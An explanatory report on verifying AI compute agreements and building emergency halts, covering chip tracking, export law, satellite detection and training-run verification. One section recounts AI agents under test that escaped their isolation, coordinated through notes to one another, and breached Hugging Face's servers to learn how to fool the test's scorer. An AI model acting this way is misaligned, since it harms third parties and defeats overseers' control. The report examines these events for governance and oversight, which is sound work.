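# Verification mechanisms and emergency circuit breakers for AI compute

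## Why verification and emergency powers over AI compute are discussed together

Compute is the hardware, and the calculations done on it, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Two sets of proposals would give governments some control over it. The first covers verification, which means checking whether a company or state is keeping a commitment about its chips, using evidence that the company or state cannot easily falsify. One such commitment is a promise not to train a model above a certain size. The second covers emergency powers, which are the legal authority and technical means to halt AI work that has become dangerous.

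Researchers often study either verification or emergency powers without covering the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways to verify compliance and exclude enforcement. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, name compute as the main point of intervention for a halt, but they deal mostly with non-emergency measures and put emergency shutdown in an appendix. This division is reasonable for papers but would work poorly for institutions, because nobody can switch off a chip without knowing where it is, and a government is unlikely to keep its own chips off if it cannot see that a rival's are off too.

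### Why hardware can be governed

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work. Researchers give a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents because Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a compute threshold as a quantity above which a violation becomes possible, and explains that an agreement can set it as a total (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP/s).

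Training a model takes far more hardware than inference, which is running the finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the training of a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model runs on a single cluster of only a few. A government that wants to stop people from using an existing model may therefore have to find much smaller installations than one that wants to stop a training run.

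*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. A summary by some of the same researchers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung et al.), gives four properties that support this case. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because someone can withhold them or take them away, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or models. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and knows what each can do. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms, sometimes only one, at the critical steps. Several of the full paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the summary tells readers to be suspicious for that reason.

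All of this holds for large amounts of compute and weakens as the amounts shrink. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, and the estimates that Barnett collects range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years at the low rate, and three at the high one. The high rate seems unlikely to last two years, but nobody has established the true figure. Heim and colleagues respond that the most capable models at any given time will stay with a few large actors as long as more compute keeps producing more capability. That is somewhat reassuring if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but much less so if it lies in an absolute level of capability that thousands of people will eventually be able to afford. They also point out that AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that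 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would therefore also catch many harmless ones.

### From finding chips to holding a halt

A halt that works has to get through seven steps:

1. Locate: find the AI chips.
2. Check: establish what workload they are running.
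3. Inspect: send people to look, on a schedule or at short notice.
4. Trigger: recognise the observation that should set off a halt.
5. Order: have someone with the authority to require it.
6. Carry out: stop the workload, by anything from limiting one model to cutting the power.
7. Hold and resume: keep the chips off, across borders if need be, and decide when they may run again.

Verification covers locating, checking and inspecting, and emergency powers cover the later steps, which depend on the earlier ones succeeding. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the operator of a monitored facility can cut power to every chip from a single point, so shutdown remains possible even if all subtler controls fail. That option does not help with a facility that nobody has found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the same limit for workload checks, which work only on chips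 that inspectors already monitor and so cannot rule out training in a small secret data centre. An emergency order issued while such facilities remain hidden would stop the honest operators and leave the dishonest ones running, which is arguably worse than the situation before the order.

The dependence also runs in the other direction. Barnett argues that states will agree to prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are restraining themselves too. If two governments have ordered a halt and neither trusts the other's monitoring equipment, he suggests that, as a last resort, each could power off or physically disconnect its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that they are off. This is much easier to verify than what a running chip is doing, because the inspectors don't need to learn anything about the code, but a chip that is off earns nothing. Governments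 that can better check what running chips are doing have to switch off fewer of them, which is perhaps the strongest practical reason for designing verification and emergency powers together.

In this setting, a circuit breaker is a rule set in advance that halts an activity when a specified trigger occurs and defines how the activity may resume. The halt can be automatic or follow a human decision. A kill switch is only the technical ability to shut a system down, and a company can have a working one without any rule about when to use it. (The term "circuit breaker" also refers to an unrelated technique for training safer models, which interrupts harmful output inside the model.)

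### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI was in roughly that position in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the longer technical report OpenAI published with it, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it carried out the investigation with the research group Redwood Research.

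The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the other agents or the internet. But the agents found a way to reach the internet through an internal software service they all shared, and they also used it to leave notes for each other. Many agents had received tasks with no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

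METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. From 11 to 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR, they seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

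METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment. For much of the analysis, they relied on AI tools that they call often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the text, though METR states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation's limited scope is a bigger problem. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement covered neither OpenAI's safeguards nor the company's own investigation of the incident. METR's work therefore provides an outside check on the numbers of agents and messages, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, still depends mostly on what OpenAI has said.

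That account is unflattering to OpenAI, which gives it some credibility. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the shared service down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

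Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, this time because agents had been breaking into its own infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, called Hugging Face, and worked out that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. That was nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it had reports that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

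Anyone designing a circuit breaker can learn more from the alert of 27 June than from the size of the swarm. The agents were running in OpenAI's own test environment, so nobody had to search for the chips, and the company needed no one's permission to stop the test. People investigated the alert and judged that the run could continue. A rule requiring a stop after such an alert might have changed that, though it is not clear that it would have prevented the attack. OpenAI stopped on 5 July but had no condition for resuming, and it started again two days later even though its response leaders had not understood what the message board meant.

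The harm was also modest compared with what emergency powers are meant for. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports no effect on its customers. The agents were trying to get a high score on a test.

### Building before a crisis or after one

If a worse emergency moves as fast as this one did, governments will have to rely on whatever already exists. Scher and Thiergart sort verification mechanisms into those that governments could put in place quickly, given the political will, and those that need work long beforehand. Their appendix "Mechanisms Needed Early" lists six of the latter.

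| Mechanism | What it is for | Lead time or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processors on or beside AI chips ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") | Recording or restricting what a chip does, in a way that resists tampering | 1–3 years to add to existing chips; 2–5 years for new chips, including the time to replace most of the stock |
| A data centre that rival states both trust | Re-running samples of declared work to confirm the declaration | Possibly years of joint work, since any supplier could have planted a weakness |
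| Tracking and concentrating existing chips | Knowing where to look | No estimate; chips already sold lack secure means of reporting their location |
| Tracking and concentrating the chip supply chain | Making secret production infeasible | No estimate |
| Chips that can do inference but not training | Letting people use models while large training runs stay off | At least 2 years, then mass production; may prove impossible |
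| Strong security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Keeping a model in a few places where its use can be monitored | Possibly many years against the most capable states |

These are rough estimates by two researchers in November 2024. Little suggests that the remaining time has shortened much since then, since Barnett still wrote in August 2026 that chip monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Barnett and the two researchers all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 paper gives the institute's view that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. A good part of the detailed work on halts therefore comes from people who already favor one.

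Some verification measures would not take years to set up. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. So the argument from lead times is weaker for a blunt halt, because a government that knows where the chips are can cut the power and let inspectors in. It cannot improvise a halt that stops training while people go on using existing models. In a fast emergency, it would have to choose between shutting down nearly everything and doing nothing, and the disruption from a near-total shutdown might well keep it from acting.

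Barnett also argues for starting early because some losses are nearly irreversible. Chips spread, and smuggled ones leave no formal records. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner has no known way to prove that every copy has been deleted, because ordinary training scatters copies across many machines and the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. A halt would then also have to cover inference, which can run on clusters small enough to hide. Since nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting before there are clear signs. This has the usual weakness of precautionary arguments, because the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing a reluctant minister that next year would be too late.

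The argument against preparing early is that political will comes only after a crisis, so plans made beforehand are not carried out. Barnett partly agrees, writing that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today but may do so once they believe it necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will. Events in July fit the sceptics' view, since members of the US Congress introduced a bill requiring kill switches two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Early action also carries risks. Scher and Thiergart warn that tighter export controls on chips could speed up the development of China's own chip industry. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive control of compute can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments, and that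 thresholds go out of date quickly. A sceptic could add that mechanisms built before a crisis may not suit the one that occurs.

Those who want to start now reply that monitoring research and mandatory reporting of chip stocks do not require a prior decision to halt. They also doubt that a useful crisis will arrive in time. The sceptics' approach would require an emergency severe enough to make governments act, but slow enough to leave them the years needed to get the hardware ready. One investigator of the July incident, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

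## Locating AI chips and finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever someone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be monitored. They divide this into three sub-problems. *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition* means getting every new chip into a monitored facility. *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding undeclared chips that people already own. *Preventing escape from the control regime* means ensuring that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring and much less on bringing chips under monitoring. In their analysis, however, detecting hidden capacity is the part that fails first.

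### Tracking new chips

Only a few companies carry out the main steps in making AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. TSMC also dominates packaging, and no competitor is near its scale or yield. Packaging is a natural stage at which to count frontier chips, since most of them go through TSMC's plants.

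Koopmanschap and Barten describe a tracking system in which a monitoring body records every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. Governments refuse by default any transfer of chips or chipmaking machines out of the system, and they stop production at any factory whose output they cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough today, because in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of plants. They consider only the engineering, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which would be enormous if the plants were Taiwan's.

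Nobody can currently build a factory for frontier chips without others noticing, so secret chip factories are not a pressing worry. This could change if much simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work. Even then, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. This gap is strange, because a registry goes out of date as chips break, move and change owners. To keep it accurate, a government has to send people to check on the chips or have the chips report their locations.

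### Location checks

The usual way to check a chip's location remotely is to measure how long it takes to answer a signal. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the technique in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives t milliseconds after the server sends its signal can be at most 150 × t km away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and therefore not in mainland China.

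The method can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a slow network also delays the response. A chip that doesn't respond may have left the country, or it may be in a repair shop or switched off, so someone has to check in person. In an emergency, once a halt has cut the power, none of the chips can respond, and the authorities would have to rely on previously recorded locations.

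Nvidia has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it presented the software as an optional service for data centre operators to monitor the health of their graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip it sells. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, runs a small program on each host computer that reports to a cloud service, and Nvidia can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the purpose is to verify chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

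The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. 100,000 GPUs is about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The requirement weakens one objection to chip tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called it untested and possibly infeasible, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Nvidia now requires it of some of its own customers.

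A tool that an American company runs for American auditors is suited to export control, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement with China. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Nvidia denies that there are any, and software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security. They may well be right, but an agreement would need a version that Chinese engineers could examine for themselves.

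### Smuggling cases and American law

The United States is building its tracking system to keep chips out of China, and smuggling cases show that it is still far from achieving this. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips from a third country that imported them legally, in shipments that range from a handful to 10,000 GPUs. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 over chips sent through Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro also face charges over about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, apparently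 in the same March case. That article also mentions an October report that linked 32 restricted GPUs to the state-owned operator China Telecom, a lucky discovery made because someone had left a monitoring tool exposed.

The enforcement process used against Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was too slow to support an emergency halt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises reporting by The New York Times that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. About a year later, on 23 November 2026, it put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology.

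Congress has been working on a location verification requirement for exported chips since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga's later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year and is less strict about the method. An exporter could use delay measurements, periodic audits at the customer's site, or regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are still there. The Commerce Department could record each exported chip's location and current user, and require sellers and distributors to supply that information.

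That record would be the nearest thing yet to a chip registry with legal force, but Huizenga's text limits its use in a halt. The text exempts chips inside the United States, so the record would not help an American president find American data centres or help a rival check on them. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require hardware changes or anything that restricts how a chip works, such as a kill switch. The department can also waive the requirements if it finds that they overburden American competitiveness and that foreign chips outside the rules have become plentiful.

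According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed gave the bill its final push. Eastland reports that by 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

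A second measure, in force since 19 November 2026, is a BIS restriction on remote access, which means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer cannot stay under it by splitting work between them. The rule also covers chips already installed if their use changes, and sellers must keep records of how data centres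 check who their customers are.

These customer checks may be more useful for verification than the restriction itself, because they would show who is using large clusters as well as who bought them. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, and that it had lobbied for a statute to extend its powers. Congress has not passed that statute. Other governments can also collect this information at home. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which is close to a national declaration system.

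### Finding the chips already in the field

Most existing chips would be declared to a monitoring system when their owners' governments join an agreement. Finding the rest is the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only about 3 million (15% of the total). Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with the power to demand records should do considerably better.

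Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt of power.

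Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that detection mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and gets much worse below that.

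The best test of this is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. These results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW detection stops working. The hit rate also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake, and the number of inspectors needed to search a whole country depends on that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size but not how small a facility could be found, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

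Electricity records are a second, independent source of evidence. Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility will notice a 10 MW customer, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A 2023 estimate, which probably undercounts Chinese data centres, found between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. An inspectorate could check that many. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and a 0.1 MW load resembles those of millions of ordinary businesses.

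People may be a better source than satellite images for finding sites this small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods and relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence to find hidden data centres. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments could start them soon. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. This method also weakens as facilities shrink, because they have fewer employees, though a single whistleblower can still expose a building that satellites would miss. The paper is a working paper from RAND, an American research institute, and had not been peer reviewed.

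All of these estimates assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. They also say that little research exists on how well concealment works.

### What a hidden cluster could do

Whether missing a 1,000-chip site matters depends on what it could compute before anyone found it. The time t that a cluster needs to reach a compute threshold is

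t = C / (N × p × u)

where C is the threshold in FLOP, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and u the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 0.4 is a reasonable utilisation for a large training run. Ten thousand H100s then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

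| H100-equivalents | Power | Can satellites find it, if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Doubtful | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 289 days | 8 years | 792 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds set by four of the eight proposals. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would each prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and require licences for those above 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 and monitor both runs above 10^22 and clusters larger than 16 H100s.

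Satellites are good enough to verify a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster small enough to escape them would need about eight years for the run, and its owner would probably do better to wait for faster chips. Satellites are not enough for a limit of 10^25, since 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building can finish in under ten months. No method that looks at buildings from outside can verify a limit of 10^24, because 1,000 chips reach it in a month and even 100 reach it within a year. Verifying such a limit would depend almost entirely on chip records and on people who report what they know. The American remote-access rule already has this problem, as its limit of about 750 H100s is far below what satellites can pick out.

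Two of the proposals also limit speed, which is easier to check because it depends only on the number and type of chips. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and Aguirre would prohibit those above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). Satellites can find clusters that large, but not clusters near the two proposals' licensing thresholds, which are about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

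Inspectors can also use the formula to calculate how much time they have to intervene. A cluster of 100,000 chips reaches 10^25 FLOP in three days, so a monthly visit would come too late to stop it.

### Does counting chips have a future?

Sceptics argue that efforts to locate chips and find undeclared data centres will soon be futile. They expect better algorithms to reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, and better hardware to let those chips fit into smaller buildings. They also expect developers to learn to train models over slow connections, which would let them spread the work over many sites, or even over consumer GPUs that no registry covers.

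Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model, but estimates of its rate vary widely. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the lowest rate Barnett collected, a factor of 3 per year, 10,000 chips could train it in the same time after about two years, and 1,000 after about four. At the highest rate, a factor of 60 per year, the requirement would fall to 10,000 chips in seven months and 1,000 in just over a year. Satellites would therefore stop being useful against that model sometime between next year and the end of the decade, which is too wide a range to plan around. Better hardware shortens the time further, because satellite detection is limited by a site's power and cooling, and 10 MW of newer, more efficient chips amounts to more than 10,000 H100-equivalents.

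There is less evidence on distributed training. Koopmanschap and Barten name low-bandwidth training as one of the trends that make a threshold harder to maintain, but they do not estimate how fast it is advancing. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of chips among the things that inspectors must rule out, and BIS included linked data centres in its rule. A violator who spreads the work across more sites has to deal with more landlords, electricity contracts and employees, and has to move data between the sites over outside networks, whereas a single cluster keeps nearly all of that traffic on site. It is unclear how much this would help an inspector, because low-bandwidth methods are designed to reduce that traffic.

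But the objection is mostly about finding buildings, and it applies much less to counting chips as they leave the factory. A chip that the monitoring body recorded at the packaging plant stays in its records whether it goes into a cluster of 100,000 or of 16. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips does not stop working at any particular cluster size, though diverting enough of them gets easier as the number required falls. If tracking works, the hidden stock cannot grow after the agreement begins, so a search for hidden chips is needed only once, at the start.

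Falling thresholds are therefore a reason to start counting chips early. Every month without a registry adds chips that inspectors will later have to find by other means, and those means are getting weaker. But if consumer GPUs become sufficient for dangerous training, a registry of AI chips will not cover them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that case to further research. A registry also does little against someone who runs a finished model on a few chips. Counting is most useful for preventing the training of new frontier models, and it will be useful for years rather than decades.

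### Readiness

Satellites can already find most large data centres that nobody is hiding, and the chip supply chain is concentrated enough that chips could be counted when they are packaged. The United States has export licence records, the new remote-access rule and Nvidia's software on a small share of chips. No government or international body keeps a general registry of AI chips.

Given the political will, governments could within months order companies to declare their chips, start whistleblower programmes and begin recording new chips at packaging plants. Location checks on chips exported from the United States would take about a year after the Chip Security Act passes. Tracing the millions of chips already sold and building a registry that both the US and Chinese governments trust would probably take years. Finding facilities well below 10 MW would probably also take years and may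 never become reliable.

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, but Congress did not move to require location checks until smugglers had allegedly shipped billions of dollars' worth of hardware and Nvidia was in the middle of a scandal.

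## Checking what declared chips are computing

A registry can show that a declared data centre holds 100,000 AI chips, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Inspectors could find out if the operator gave them access to its computers, but these hold model weights, private data and sometimes military secrets, which hardly any company or government would let a rival copy. The verifier (the government or agency that checks compliance) therefore has to establish what the chips computed without seeing the weights, the data or, ideally, the code.

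Baker and colleagues split this into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that an operator's declared work took place as described and followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The second is harder because it means proving a negative. An operator can hand over an accurate record of 99% of its work and leave out the 1% that breaks the agreement.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

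Much of the later work builds on a scheme that Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds in memory. It computes a hash of the copy, which is a short code that practically no other data could produce, and stores the hash where the operator cannot change it.
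2. The operator keeps a training record, which contains the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a training record that leads to those weights.
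5. The two sides re-run randomly chosen segments of the training on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both trust and that has no outside connection. They start from one saved copy of the model, process the same data, and compare the result W′ with the next saved copy W. The segment passes if ‖W − W′‖ < ε, where ε is a small allowance for hardware noise.
6. The cluster checks the record against the agreement's rules and releases only the verdict.

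The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier relies on sampling. If a share f of the segments is false, k random checks find at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer cheating takes more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding misreporting in 0.1% of records. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not the total number, so it doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

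However, 1% of a large facility's annual work can be enough for a training run above 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. To catch a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same facility with 95% probability, the verifier would need about 3,800 checks. The formula also assumes that checking a false segment always reveals that it is false. If checks catch only half of the false segments, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

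Shavit applies the same reasoning to inspecting chips. At full speed, 314 H100s can complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP in a year. If an operator hides them among 100,000 others, each random inspection has about a 0.3% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot, and 771 inspections over the year give a 90% chance of finding at least one. For the whole world, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that about 232,000 inspections a year would be needed. That would take some 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would require roughly ten times as many inspectors.

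The scheme depends most on the re-runs, which are also its least certain part. Researchers have fooled the original version of the test with forged records, and Shavit left open how to design a version that a well-funded operator could not fool. He also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Six layers and a five-year estimate

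Baker and colleagues expand this approach into six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer could verify compliance alone if states built it fully, so the system could still work if one failed. They base this on published research and 18 expert interviews, but nobody has tested the whole system.

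In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar design from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train models across scattered sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that agreements must cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. Their scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in every data centre, plus one data centre, verified by both sides, that can process secret data without revealing it. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. For agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies, they answer "no" for today and "maybe" for five years from now.

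### Security features inside the chip

Recent Nvidia AI chips support confidential computing, which runs software in an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how an outsider can trust an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a statement of exactly which software is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. This would let a verifier confirm that a chip is running approved code while the weights and data stay hidden.

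The guarantee fails if the secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles its own keys. Both are realistic when the operator is a state that has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years attacking them. Shavit accepts that unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, and relies on inspectors to spot the damage most such attacks leave. China's suspicion of backdoors in Nvidia's chips is also an obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique that could rule out sabotage by a highly capable adversary during a chip's design or manufacture.

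*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending these features from single chips to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check. A more ambitious idea is a meter in each chip that counts the FLOP it performs. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but they are meant for debugging, and an operator could interfere with them.

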